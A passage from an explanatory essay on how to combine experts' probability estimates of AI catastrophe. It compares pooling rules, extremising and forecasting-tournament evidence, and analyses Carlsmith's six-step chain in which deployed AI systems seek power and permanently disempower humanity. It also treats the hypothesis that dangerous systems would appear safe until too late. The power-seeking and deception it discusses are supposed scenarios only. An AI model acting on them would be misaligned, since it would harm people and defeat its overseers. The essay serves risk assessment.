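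Suppose an analyst with a prior of 5% treated these as 241 independent reports of 10%. Each report would slightly more than double the odds, and together they would raise the odds to about $10^{77}$ to 1 in favor of catastrophe. With a prior of 50%, the same reports would put the odds at about $10^{230}$ to 1 against. If the correlation is 0.9 instead, the 241 reports count as 1.1 independent ones, and the analyst ends up at 10.8% from the 5% prior and 8.0% from the 50% prior.

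Kauk thinks the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments. They probably reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by how developers trained the models to behave. The models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters 18% of the time. The answers also agreed on the cause, with 88% naming loss of control. An analyst who already has the human surveys should therefore give the models very little extra weight, however many models there are.

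The models aren't exact copies of one another. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% among the cheapest models to 13.2% among the most expensive, and Kauk notes that expensive models tend to be more capable. Newer models also agreed more closely, with a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points, against 5.5 for older ones. Better models could be converging on a well-founded answer, or they could just share more of their training data. Kauk suggests withholding published estimates from training to see whether the answers persist, which would directly test how much the models depend on those estimates.

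### When linear pooling agrees with Bayes' theorem

Suppose the experts start from a common prior and each updates it on private evidence. A linear pool with positive weights can then match the supra-Bayesian answer only if the experts are certain to report the same probability. Baccelli and Stewart describe this result, which is due to Dawid and colleagues and to Bradley.

Experts who correctly update a common prior are calibrated according to that prior. If they might disagree, averaging their reports gives an underconfident, and therefore uncalibrated, result. The supra-Bayesian answer is calibrated, so a linear pool cannot match it.

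This is a strong argument against averaging the reports of experts who share a model. It doesn't apply when each report is the risk under one of several rival models, because the linear pool is then correct.

Bayes' theorem can lead to the linear pool in another way. Genest and Schervish (1985), in *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating*, consider an analyst who has specified only the average reports they expect from the experts, not the full likelihoods. If the updating formula must also satisfy a consistency condition, the result is a weighted average of the experts' probabilities and the analyst's own prior.

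Choosing the wrong rule worsens the score by about the same amount in either direction. In simulations by Tammet and colleagues, averaging pairs of reports based on independent evidence worsened the logarithmic score by 0.089 bits per question. When only one of two interpretations of a question applied, so that averaging was correct, multiplying the odds worsened it by 0.085 bits and did worse than answering 50% every time.

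### When geometric pooling agrees with it

In the card game, A and B could each report a probability for each of the three possible winners. A would give 0% to A, 50% to B and 50% to C, and B would give 50% to A, 0% to B and 50% to C. The geometric pool of these reports correctly gives C 100%, while the linear pool gives C 50% and A and B 25% each.

Baccelli and Stewart prove that this holds in general. They assume that the experts share a prior, that each learns that some worlds are impossible, and that each reports a probability for every world. They also assume that everyone knows what each expert might have learned. Under these assumptions, the geometric pool equals the supra-Bayesian answer. It gives 0% to any world that someone has ruled out, and the remaining worlds keep the relative probabilities they had under the prior. The weights make no difference as long as they are nonzero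 and sum to 1, so the result is correct even if the best-informed expert has the smallest weight.

These conditions hardly ever hold for estimates of AI risk. Experts publish a single probability, and geometrically pooling two bare reports of 50% gives 50%, which is the wrong answer in the card game. Most evidence about AI makes some worlds less likely without ruling them out. Experts with rival threat models also often start from different priors. Baccelli and Stewart quote the economist Robert Aumann, who thought that reconciling people's probabilities makes sense as a way of exchanging information, but not if their priors differ to begin with.

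### The order of the reports

Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Jeffrey Pooling*, defend the multiplicative pool, which they call upco, for people who can't carry out the full procedure. Someone who reads a columnist's forecast may never have considered how likely the columnist was to make it. They can still combine the columnist's probability with their own and then adjust their other beliefs to fit. If their probability for an event $E$ changes to $x$, their new probability for any other event $H$ is:

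$$P'(H) = P(H\mid E)\,x + P(H\mid \neg E)\,(1-x)$$

This adjustment is called Jeffrey conditionalisation. Pettigrew and Weisberg argue that someone who reads two columns about different events should end up with the same beliefs whichever column they read first.

Averaging fails this test because the result can depend on which expert the analyst hears first. Suppose an analyst gives superhuman AI by 2050 a probability of 50%, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% if it arrives by then and 2% if it doesn't, or 11% overall. One expert puts the risk of catastrophe at 50%. Another gives superhuman AI by 2050 a probability of 90%. If the analyst averages the relevant probability with each expert's in turn, the risk of catastrophe ends at 36.7% when the catastrophe expert comes first and 32.3% when the other does. Multiplying the analyst's odds by each expert's odds gives 18.2% in either order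 because multiplication is commutative.

Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that upco is the only rule that always passes this test and also has four other properties. The rule must treat the two people symmetrically, change smoothly as their probabilities change, return 50% when both say 50%, and give a result that rises with one person's probability when the other says 50%. Upco can differ greatly from averaging. It combines 40% and 80% into 73%, while averaging gives 60%.

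The requirement to keep 50% when both say 50% is the problem for AI risk. Pettigrew and Weisberg defend it by arguing that two people with no opinion don't gain one by talking. That is reasonable for a close election, but someone who gives AI catastrophe a 50% chance has a definite opinion. In the example, the expert who said 50% had no effect on the result. If that expert had said 40%, the analyst's estimate would have fallen from 11% to 7.6%, even though the expert was much more worried than the analyst.

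Dropping that requirement allows other rules that don't depend on order. An analyst could multiply the odds and divide by the odds of some neutral starting point, such as 5%. A given report would then change the odds by the same factor whenever it arrived, so the order still wouldn't matter, and two reports of 50% would combine to 95%. The order argument therefore supports multiplying odds, but it doesn't determine which probability should count as having no opinion. That probability is again the prior, and the panel's result ranged from 0.005% to 98.1% depending on its value.

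In *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024), Pettigrew and Weisberg justify upco differently. Building on work by Dietrich, they explain that for opinions about an objective chance, such as a coin's bias, upco in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own.

### Nobody knows the likelihoods

For weather forecasts, an analyst can estimate everything the procedure needs from records of what each forecaster said before wet days and before dry days, and how often they were wrong together. According to Koliander and colleagues, a full calculation generally requires the experts' priors, the likelihoods they used and any dependence between their observations, in addition to their reports. There are no records of what experts say before an AI catastrophe, and if one happened, there might be nobody left to compile them.

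Some methods need less information. De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2023), in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, study a decision-maker who knows how each source's reports depend on the state of the world but not how the sources are correlated. With two possible states and two possible actions, the strategy with the best guaranteed result uses one source and ignores the others. A minister deciding whether to adopt a single precaution faces a choice of this form, so consulting a larger panel might not improve the guarantee. But to use the result, the minister would have to know how often an expert would say 50% in a world heading for catastrophe and in one that isn't, and the minister doesn't know this for even one expert.

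Estimates of how experts' errors correlate could be badly wrong if they come from track records on other questions, the obvious substitute for a track record on catastrophe. Two researchers might make unrelated errors about benchmarks and still make the same error about catastrophe, because both rely on the argument that capable systems will seek power.

The analyst must therefore judge the likelihoods, and that judgment depends on the analyst's own threat model. An analyst who holds the normal-technology view and starts at 1% may think that alarmed reports come mostly from a small community with a shared speculative literature, which would exist whether or not AI was dangerous. Those reports are then equally likely either way, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the analyst stays at 1%. An analyst who expects humans to lose control and starts at 50% may think that dangerous systems would appear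 safe until it was too late. Calm reports would then be equally likely whether or not catastrophe was coming, so this analyst stays at 50%. Both have applied Bayes' theorem correctly to the same reports, and the experts have not changed either estimate.

It is even uncertain whether widespread alarm among experts should raise or lower the probability of catastrophe. Alarm could be a sign of real danger, but it could also lead governments to act, in which case experts might sound more alarmed in the worlds that turn out safe. How much a warning reduces the risk depends on how well institutions respond, which is one of the main points on which the threat models differ.

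An analyst who gives some probability to both models can update on the reports within each one, then average the results, weighting each model by its probability given the reports. If the two models start with equal weight and make the reports equally likely, the result is the average of 1% and 50%, or 25.5%. This is a linear pool of the probabilities the analyst reaches under each model, using the analyst's own weights. The experts' reports can affect the probability within each model, where the multiplicative pool or its correlated version may apply, and can also shift the weights if one model made those reports more likely.

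The procedure remains useful as a check on how far expert opinion should move an analyst. To go from 1% to 10%, an analyst must believe that the reports are 11 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. To go from 50% to 5%, they must believe that the reports are 19 times as likely in the safe world. Either belief is hard to defend if experts would disagree this much in both kinds of world. If the reports are at most three times as likely in one kind of world as in the other, an analyst who starts at 5% should end between 1.7% and 13.6%. One who starts at 1% should end no higher than 2.9%, and one who starts at 50% should end no lower than 25%.

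## How the rules score on questions with known answers

Forecasters have given probabilities for thousands of questions about elections, wars and technology whose answers are now known. Researchers can apply each pooling rule to those forecasts and see which rule would have come closest to the actual outcomes. These tests don't depend on anyone's choice of axioms or likelihoods, but the questions are very different from whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

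### Two scores and the rules that match them

The Brier score of a forecast $p$ is $(p-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score, written here as a loss, is $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability the forecast gave to what happened. Lower is better for both. A forecast of 50% has a Brier score of 0.25 and a logarithmic score of 0.69 whether or not the event happens. With either score, forecasters get the best expected result by reporting the probability they believe.

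The scores differ most in how much they penalize confident mistakes. Someone who gives a 0.1% chance to an event that then happens gets a Brier score of 0.998, close to the maximum of 1, so a forecast of 0.001% would have scored hardly any worse. The logarithmic score, which has no maximum, would have risen from 6.9 to 11.5.

In *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, Neyman and Roughgarden prove that each score has a matching pooling rule. The geometric pool's guaranteed improvement over a randomly chosen expert is the largest possible under the logarithmic score, and the linear pool's is the largest possible under the Brier score. If two experts say 10% and 50%, the linear pool is 30% and the geometric pool is 25%:

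| Score | Forecast | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Expert chosen at random | 0.530 | 0.130 |
| Brier | Linear pool (30%) | 0.490 | 0.090 |
| Logarithmic | Expert chosen at random | 1.498 | 0.399 |
| Logarithmic | Geometric pool (25%) | 1.386 | 0.288 |

Whatever the outcome, the linear pool beats the experts' average Brier score by 0.04, and the logarithmic pool beats their average logarithmic score by 0.11. The Brier gain is constant because the experts' average squared error equals the squared error of their mean plus the variance of their reports. Both reports are 20 percentage points from the mean of 30%, so the variance is $0.2^2$, or 0.04.

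*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses similar reasoning to justify averaging repeated forecasts from a language model, but notes that this reasoning doesn't show that averaging log-odds improves the Brier score. For the invented panel of three, averaging log-odds could make the score worse. If a catastrophe happened, the geometric pool's 3.6% forecast would have a Brier score of 0.93, while the three members' scores would average 0.72.

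To Neyman and Roughgarden, choosing a score means judging which differences between probabilities matter. A 0.1% chance of a major hurricane may not be worth preparing for, while 1% could justify a lot of preparation and 10% an evacuation. They therefore favour the logarithmic score and the geometric pool for such forecasts. They add that a calibrated weather model gives a very low probability only when there is good evidence for it. A consultant looking for close elections doesn't need to tell 0.1% from 1%, and might reasonably prefer the linear pool.

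A government dealing with AI risk also needs to tell small probabilities apart, but it can't check its experts' calibration against past catastrophes the way meteorologists can check theirs against past storms.

### Geopolitical questions and Metaculus

We can't tell which rule will score better on real forecasts just from a guarantee that it improves on a random expert. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) tested several rules on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people. The best was a geometric pool with extremising, an adjustment that moves the pooled probability further from 50%. Even without extremising, the geometric pool had better Brier scores than the average and the median.

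A later comparison used 847 resolved yes/no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. Half of the questions had at least 78 forecasters. The analyst scored each rule with equal weights, then with more weight on recently updated forecasts:

| Rule | Brier, equal weights | Logarithmic, equal weights | Brier, recent weighted more | Logarithmic, recent weighted more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.138 | 0.438 | 0.122 | 0.392 |
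| Median | 0.134 | 0.417 | 0.121 | 0.380 |
| Geometric pool | 0.130 | 0.409 | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Geometric pool, log-odds × 2.5 | 0.131 | 0.430 | 0.115 | 0.386 |

The plain geometric pool beat the median and the linear pool (the average) on both scores, even though the Brier score matches the linear pool in theory. But giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the linear pool's Brier score by 0.016, twice as much as switching to the geometric pool with equal weights.

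A geometric mean of the raw probabilities scored slightly better than the proper geometric pool, which rescales the results so that "yes" and "no" sum to 100%. Leaving out the rescaling lowers every forecast, which probably helped because Metaculus users tended to overestimate the chance of "yes". A comparison like this can therefore mislead, because a rule can score well by cancelling a bias that another group of forecasters might not have.

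A defender of averaging raised a similar objection to the geometric pool's success. The forecasters in these tests were underconfident as a group, so a rule that gives more extreme answers would do better even if averaging log-odds had no other advantage. To test this, a supporter of the geometric pool extremised both pools by factors from 1 to 3 and compared the best version of each. The two had the same Brier score, and the geometric pool did better only on the logarithmic score, so much of its original lead came from giving more extreme answers.

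### Extremising, and how to choose the factor

Extremising multiplies the average log-odds by a factor $a$ greater than 1:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

For example, a factor of 2 turns a pooled forecast of 75% (odds of 3 to 1) into 90% (9 to 1).

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why this can help. First, probabilities stop at 0% and 100%, so random errors near either end tend to pull forecasts towards the middle. If the right answer is 97%, a forecast can be 30 points too low but at most three points too high. Second, forecasters hold different pieces of information, which is also why an average of calibrated forecasts is underconfident.

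*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) analyses the second reason mathematically, using an average on the probit scale, which behaves much like log-odds. If some forecasters have more information than others, this average needs extremising more often than not, but in many cases extremising makes the forecast worse.

The right factor depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. In Kahn's model, with a prior of 50%, the factor equals the number of independent experts that the panel is worth. For a large panel, this is 2.5 when the correlation is 0.4, and 1.5 when the correlation is about 0.67. According to *Extremizing with the logistic model*, Neyman and Roughgarden's theoretical work gives a factor of about $\sqrt{3}$, or 1.73. The same piece questions the assumption behind a single factor, that everyone's log-odds are too small by the same multiple.

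Analysts usually choose the factor using past forecasts, and critics object when analysts then test it on the same forecasts. *Aggregating forecasts* points out that Satopää and colleagues fitted their factor to the data at hand, and that their statistical assumptions did not hold for the real forecasts. Fitting only one number limits overfitting, but some of the measured advantage could still come from hindsight.

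The same dispute arose over Metaculus forecasts. Extremising by a factor of 2.5 gave a worse logarithmic score than not extremising. A supporter then tried 1.5, which scored best on recent questions. A critic replied that unless forecasters are perfectly calibrated, some adjustment would always have improved their past scores. By Metaculus's own measure, its users had been 22% underconfident before 2020 but only 4% since, so a factor that corrected the old forecasts could overcorrect new ones.

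The critic then ran a fairer test, repeatedly choosing the extremising factor that worked best on the previous 100 questions and applying it to later ones. Over about 200 questions, this method performed almost the same as the plain geometric pool and the median. Extremising may also help less on sites like Metaculus, where forecasters can see one another's numbers and have already taken in some of one another's information.

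The formula also causes problems for rare events because it treats 50% as the neutral starting point. Suppose it rains on 10% of days in a desert city, and the pooled forecast for tomorrow is 30%. The forecasters have evidence of rain, so combining their separate pieces of evidence should raise the forecast. Extremising away from 50% by a factor of 1.5 lowers it to 22%, while extremising away from 10% by the same factor raises it to 46%.

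There is no agreed starting point for AI catastrophe. Extremising the panel's 3.6% by a factor of 2.5 gives 0.03% if the starting point is 50%, and 21% if it is 1%. An analyst who copies a factor from a geopolitical tournament also copies its starting point of 50%, and that would affect the result far more than the choice between the linear and geometric pools.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The geopolitical forecasts are more than a decade old, and the Metaculus comparison dates from the early 2020s. More recent tests, mostly of forecasts by language models, give the geometric pool less support.

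*AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that makes ten forecasts for each question. The choice of formula for combining them made almost no difference. The average had a Brier score of 0.1140, the median 0.1138 and a trimmed mean 0.1142, all much better than a single forecast chosen at random. An AI agent that investigated why the forecasts disagreed improved substantially on the average.

*Two Heads Are Better Than One* compares pooling rules on ForecastBench, a set of forecasting questions that Karger, Bastani and colleagues created. It divides 70 language-model forecasters into 16 overlapping comparisons and tests whether two weaker forecasters can together match the strongest. With weights learned from separate training questions, a linear pool of some weaker pair matched or beat the strongest forecaster in 11 of the 16 comparisons. In one comparison, the learned linear pool beat the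 learned log-odds pool for all 28 pairs. Adding more models did not consistently help.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* also finds that averaging log-odds does not consistently beat averaging probabilities, but it identifies one practical advantage. Averaging log-odds reduces the effect of failed model runs, which the system records as 50%. If four runs give 95% and one fails, the result falls by nine percentage points when averaging probabilities, but by only about four when averaging log-odds. People sometimes say 50% when they have no idea. If nine AI experts say 1% and a tenth says 50% for that reason, averaging probabilities gives 5.9% and averaging log-odds gives 1.6%.

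In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), Karvetski, Huang and colleagues revisited human forecasts from a geopolitical tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015 and found that the median generally did better than the average. They also had a language model grade more than 55,000 written explanations for 60 patterns of reasoning, such as using base rates or oversimplifying. Forecasters with better explanations tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.51, and using the grades improved the combined forecasts.

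This is an attractive way to weight AI experts because it needs only a written explanation, not a track record. But it was better at identifying poor forecasters than at identifying the best. Most published accounts of AI risk come from people who argue carefully, and careful arguments can start from incompatible assumptions.

### Were the more accurate forecasters more worried about AI?

If people who forecast AI progress well also agreed about catastrophe, that would be useful evidence about which threat model to believe. The best available test is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts in 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved.

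The two groups were about equally accurate. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, reports a statistically insignificant gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups of participants. Both groups were much more accurate than a sample of the educated public, but individual participants did not beat simple algorithms that assumed no change or extended current trends. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat trend extrapolation.

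Accuracy varied by subject. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and experts gave 24.6%. The biggest surprise came in July 2025, when AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3%, and experts 8.6%. The linear pool of those two figures is 5.5% and the geometric pool is 4.5%, so neither rule would have helped much.

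The experts' better forecasts on AI may not mean that they understand technology better or deserve more trust about AI risk, because experts were further from the truth than superforecasters on green technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the median expert expected $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Experts also overestimated direct capture of carbon dioxide from the air by more than superforecasters did. A general expectation of fast technological progress would explain why experts did better on AI and worse on climate.

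The institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their beliefs about existential risk, including risk from AI. This result gives no reason to dismiss either the worried participants or the sceptics as poor forecasters.

This result is weak evidence that accuracy and worry are unrelated, because 38 questions are too few to measure skill well. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) argues that luck can determine the rankings even with 100 questions. Suppose the true probability on every question is 50%. One forecaster always says 50%, and another says either 40% or 60% at random. Over 38 independent questions, the worse forecaster gets the better Brier score about 31% of the time. The tournament's questions were also not fully independent, since faster AI progress would affect several of them at once. Errors this large in measuring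 skill could hide a real link between accuracy and beliefs about AI.

More results will come in 2030, when the tournament's next set of questions resolves. The Forecasting Research Institute is also running a panel on AI progress called LEAP. The institute says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* that it hopes to identify the most accurate panelists and see what they believe about other topics.

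### What carries over to AI catastrophe

The most consistent result in these tests is that combining forecasts beats picking one forecaster at random. For the linear pool and the Brier score this is a mathematical fact, so it holds for AI catastrophe too. The tests also suggest that choosing and weighting forecasters deserves more effort than choosing the formula for combining their forecasts.

The tests are much less useful for choosing between 18.4% and 3.6% for the invented panel, partly because the rules give similar answers to most of the test questions. When ten reports fall between about 10% and 90%, the linear and geometric pools usually differ by less than three percentage points. The Metaculus data covers only probabilities from 1% to 99%, so it contains no forecast as low as the sceptic's 0.1%, which causes most of the gap between the pools on AI risk.

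Very low probabilities are also hard to test. If 100 independent events each have a 1% chance of happening, there is a 37% chance that none of them will. If each has a 0.1% chance, that rises to 90%. A hundred questions may therefore be too few to show whether an expert who says 0.1% is right or should have said 1%.

Another problem is that people can score questions about human extinction only when the answer is "no", so whoever gives the lowest probability will always have the best record. The same bias favours pooling rules that give lower probabilities. A long series of years without extinction would make the geometric pool look better than the linear pool even if the risk had been 18.4% all along.

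The disagreements in the tests also differ from those between rival threat models. Forecasters who disagree about an election mostly agree on how elections work. When experts hold rival threat models, one group may be wrong about how AI works, which would bias all of its forecasts about AI catastrophe in the same direction.

A more relevant test would use only past questions on which forecasters had split into camps with different explanations, some giving 0.1% and others 50%. On 100 questions with probabilities like the panel's, the linear pool would predict about 18 events and the geometric pool about four, a difference large enough to detect. The Metaculus comparison did not separate such questions from the rest. Some might come from old disputes about whether a new technology would work or a financial system would collapse, if the people involved wrote down probabilities before they knew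 the answer.

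## Pathways, steps and scenarios: breaking the estimate down before pooling

Experts often estimate the probability of catastrophe by breaking it into separate pathways, successive steps along one pathway, or scenarios for how AI develops. Each kind of breakdown needs different arithmetic, and the pooled answer can depend heavily on whether an analyst pools the experts' estimates for the parts or their totals.

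### Adding up pathways

Suppose one person puts the chance of an AI takeover this century at 5% and the chance of catastrophic misuse at 3%. Both can happen in the same world, so averaging these would be a mistake, and the person's total is the probability of at least one of them:

$$P(T \text{ or } M) = P(T) + P(M) - P(T \text{ and } M)$$

A person might put the probability of an AI takeover at 5% and of catastrophic misuse at 3%. The total probability that at least one happens is 5% if misuse can happen only alongside a takeover, and 8% if the two can never both happen. If they are independent, the overlap is 0.15% and the total is 7.85%. As Tammet and colleagues note, the two probabilities alone give only this range, so the person also has to judge how the pathways are related.

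That judgment matters much more for a long list. In Noetel's *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts assessed 24 AI risks and judged each more than 5% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes. If each risk were exactly 5%, the total would be 71% if they were independent but only 5% if they always happened together. Adding them gives 120%. The total also can't be lower than the largest single risk. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), the same experts saw a one-in-five chance that within five years AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm that could kill millions. Anyone who accepts that figure, and counts that outcome as a catastrophe, must put the total at 20% or more.

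The sum of several events' probabilities is the expected number of those events, so it can be greater than 1. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) estimated the chances of many possible precursors of existential risk, pooling its members' forecasts for each one with a geometric mean. For a third world war, it pooled forecasts between 10% and 40% into an estimate of 15%. The probabilities for all the precursors added up to about 1, which the forecasters interpreted as the expected number of such events. They thought the chance of at least one was somewhat lower. If the events are independent and each is unlikely, an expected number of 1 means about a 63% chance of at least one. But if ten events each have a probability of 10% and always happen together, the expected number is also 1, and the chance of at least one is only 10%.

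A survey can avoid the problem by asking which catastrophe will come first. Only one can, so those probabilities simply add up.

When several people list pathways, an analyst should work out each person's total before pooling. Of the two experts who considered takeover and an engineered pandemic independent, one gave each event 10% and the other gave each 50%. Their totals are 19% and 75%, which average 47%. Averaging each pathway first gives 30% for each event, and treating those as independent gives a total of 51%. The second method overstates the total because it ignores that the expert who worries more about one pathway also worries more about the other.

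### Carlsmith's six steps

A chain of steps leads to catastrophe only if every step happens. The best-known chain for AI comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some powerful tasks, such as science or military strategy, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people. Carlsmith gave each step a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones had happened:

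| Step, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| Their power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
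| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these gives about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to above 10%.

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so multiplying them doesn't require the steps to be independent. But people may find it hard to imagine this fully. Carlsmith warns that they may therefore treat the steps as less correlated than they are, which would make the product too low. People may also be reluctant to give any step a very high probability, in which case every extra step lowers the result. As a check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, though this check is limited because the same person chose both sets of numbers. Using low and high values for the steps gave results from about 1% to 40%.

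The product is also a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, because a catastrophe could happen without all six steps. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, even without strong incentives. Carlsmith would add one or two percentage points for such cases. The chain also leaves out misuse, which is a separate pathway.

*What are the odds?* (2025) discusses a similar problem with layers of safety, where a catastrophe requires every layer to fail. More layers make a catastrophe less likely if they fail independently, but if some depend on others, four layers in a model may amount to only two. If each layer has a 20% chance of failing, four independent layers all fail 0.16% of the time, while two fail 4% of the time. Estimating each layer's chance of failing given that the others already have would avoid this mistake.

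### Pooling steps or pooling totals

One person can multiply conditional probabilities safely, but multiplying pooled ones is riskier. Suppose catastrophe requires two steps. A sceptic gives each step 10%, for a total of 1%, and a worried expert gives each step 90%, for a total of 81%. With equal weights, the results are:

| Rule | Pool the totals | Pool each step, then multiply |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 41% | 25% |
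| Geometric | 17% | 25% |

Both rules pool each step to 50%, and half of 50% is 25%.

The two linear results differ because the experts' answers to the steps move together. If expert $i$ gives the steps probabilities $a_i$ and $b_i$, then:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i a_i b_i = \bar a\,\bar b + \mathrm{Cov}(a,b)$$

The covariance is positive when experts who give one step a high probability also tend to give the other a high probability. Here it is 0.16, the gap between 25% and 41%.

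When experts hold rival threat models, their probabilities for different steps will usually be correlated. Someone who expects AI to remain a tool will probably give low probabilities to several of Carlsmith's steps, because that belief implies that developers won't need systems that plan for themselves, that the systems won't seek power, and that people could switch them off if they did. Field's survey found that beliefs about AI cluster in this way.

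If exactly one of the two experts has the right model, and each is equally likely to be right, averaging over models gives 41%. Working through the steps gives the same answer if the weights are updated after the first step. That step has a pooled probability of 50%. If it happens, the probability that the worried expert is right rises from 50% to 90%. Weighting the worried expert's 90% estimate for the second step and the other expert's 10% accordingly gives 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10%, or 82%, and half of 82% is 41%. Keeping the weights equal gives 25% because it ignores the evidence from the first step about who is right.

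The loss grows as the chain gets longer. Suppose an analyst splits each step into two equally likely smaller ones. The sceptic now gives each of the four steps about 32%, and the worried expert gives each about 95%, so their totals are still 1% and 81%. But averaging the two experts' probabilities at each step and multiplying the averages now gives 16%. As the steps get finer, the result approaches 9%. The number of steps is a choice about presentation and shouldn't affect the risk estimate.

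Pooling each step separately can also make the result too high. Suppose one expert gives two steps probabilities of 10% and 90%, and another gives them 90% and 10%. Both put the total risk at 9%, but averaging each step and then multiplying gives 25%. If either expert's model is right, the risk is 9%.

The 25% would be right if the two disagreements were unrelated. An economist and a computer scientist might disagree about whether companies will deploy a system and, for different reasons, about whether it will seek power. Either expert could then be right about either step, which gives four possible combinations of views, with totals of 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Pooling each step separately gives the same 25% as averaging all four with equal weight, including the two that neither expert holds.

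### A survey that mixed people's answers

*Dissolving AI Risk* applied this kind of mixing in 2022. Someone posting as Froolow wrote it for an essay contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable funder. Froolow asked readers of three online communities interested in AI risk for the probability of each step in a version of Carlsmith's chain, and 42 people replied. The questions assumed that someone would invent artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities, and distinguished an AI that escapes control from one that someone deliberately orders to cause extinction.

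*Dissolving AI Risk* then created 5,000 artificial respondents. For each, Froolow's model drew an answer to every step at random from the real replies, usually from different people, and multiplied the answers together. The method came from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why humans have seen no sign of alien civilisations. It produces many low totals because the product can't be higher than the lowest answer. For example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% give 1.3%.

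About half the artificial respondents had a total below 3%, and about one in twenty had 50% or more. The geometric pool of all 5,000 totals was 1.6%, which became the essay's headline figure. The arithmetic mean of the totals was 9.65%. A commenter pointed out that, because the draws were independent, this mean should approach the product of the average answers to each step. Froolow calculated that product and got 9.74%.

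Froolow also calculated results from the real respondents' own totals, which allows the same comparison as in the two-expert example:

| Rule | Pool the respondents' own totals | Pool each step, then multiply | Pool the artificial totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 17.3% | 9.7% | 9.7% |
| Geometric | 2.3% | 18.7% | 1.6% |

Some respondents skipped questions, so small differences mean little. As before, pooling by step lowers the linear result and raises the geometric one. The same replies can therefore give estimates from 1.6% to 18.7%, depending on the pooling rule and whether it is applied step by step.

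Critics objected most to the assumption that a person's answers to different steps are unrelated. One imagined a person who gives all six steps 10% and another who gives them all 99%. Their totals are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%, but averaging their answers to each step and then multiplying the averages gives 2.6%. Froolow agreed that this was the essay's biggest limitation, but said the correlations in the survey were modest and mostly involved one step, whether safe systems are easy to build. Merging the six steps into four also hardly changed the geometric pool.

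Modest correlations can still have a large effect, because six steps form 15 pairs. Mixing the answers cut the average total from 17.3% to 9.7%. Froolow accepted that correlation might be lowering the result by about half, but thought that error was tolerable when the uncertainty spans orders of magnitude. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that low totals are common, but a weak one of a headline figure for a contest about whether the risk was nearer 3% or 15%.

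Another objection was that the 1.6% estimate couldn't serve as fair betting odds, which the contest wanted. The essay gave a 7.6% chance of living in a world where the risk was above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 35%, or 2.7%, so the overall risk can't be 1.6%. A commenter gave a simpler example of a bet that pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss. The gambler thinks the chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, so they should expect to win 25% of the time and gain $5 on average. The geometric pool of 1% and 49% is 9%, and anyone who relied on it would turn down the bet.

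Froolow replied that the choice of average was a minor point and only weakly preferred the geometric mean. The essay's main argument was that people should look at the whole spread of possible risks. Someone who learns that their house has either a 1% or a 50% chance of catching fire each year, depending on which electrician wired it, should find out who the electrician was. Insuring it as a medium-risk house would be a mistake in either case.

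The advice about the house is good, but a survey of single probabilities can't provide the spread it needs. As another commenter explained, one respondent might say 50% because they think the outcome depends on something like a coin toss, and another because they think safe AI will turn out to be either very easy or nearly impossible. Those beliefs imply very different chances of living in a low-risk world. The essay's spread shows how 42 people's answers vary when mixed, and a few people can change it a lot. When Froolow followed a suggestion to discard outlying answers, the geometric pool rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

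### Premise-based pooling

Dietrich and List (2013) give the most developed theory of pooling the parts first, in the second of two papers titled *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized*. They divide events into basic ones, called premises, and events built from them. A group first pools its probabilities for the premises, and the results limit the probabilities it can give to all other events. In their climate example, the premises are that atmospheric carbon dioxide is above some threshold, that levels above the threshold cause ice-free Arctic summers, and that Arctic summers are ice-free.

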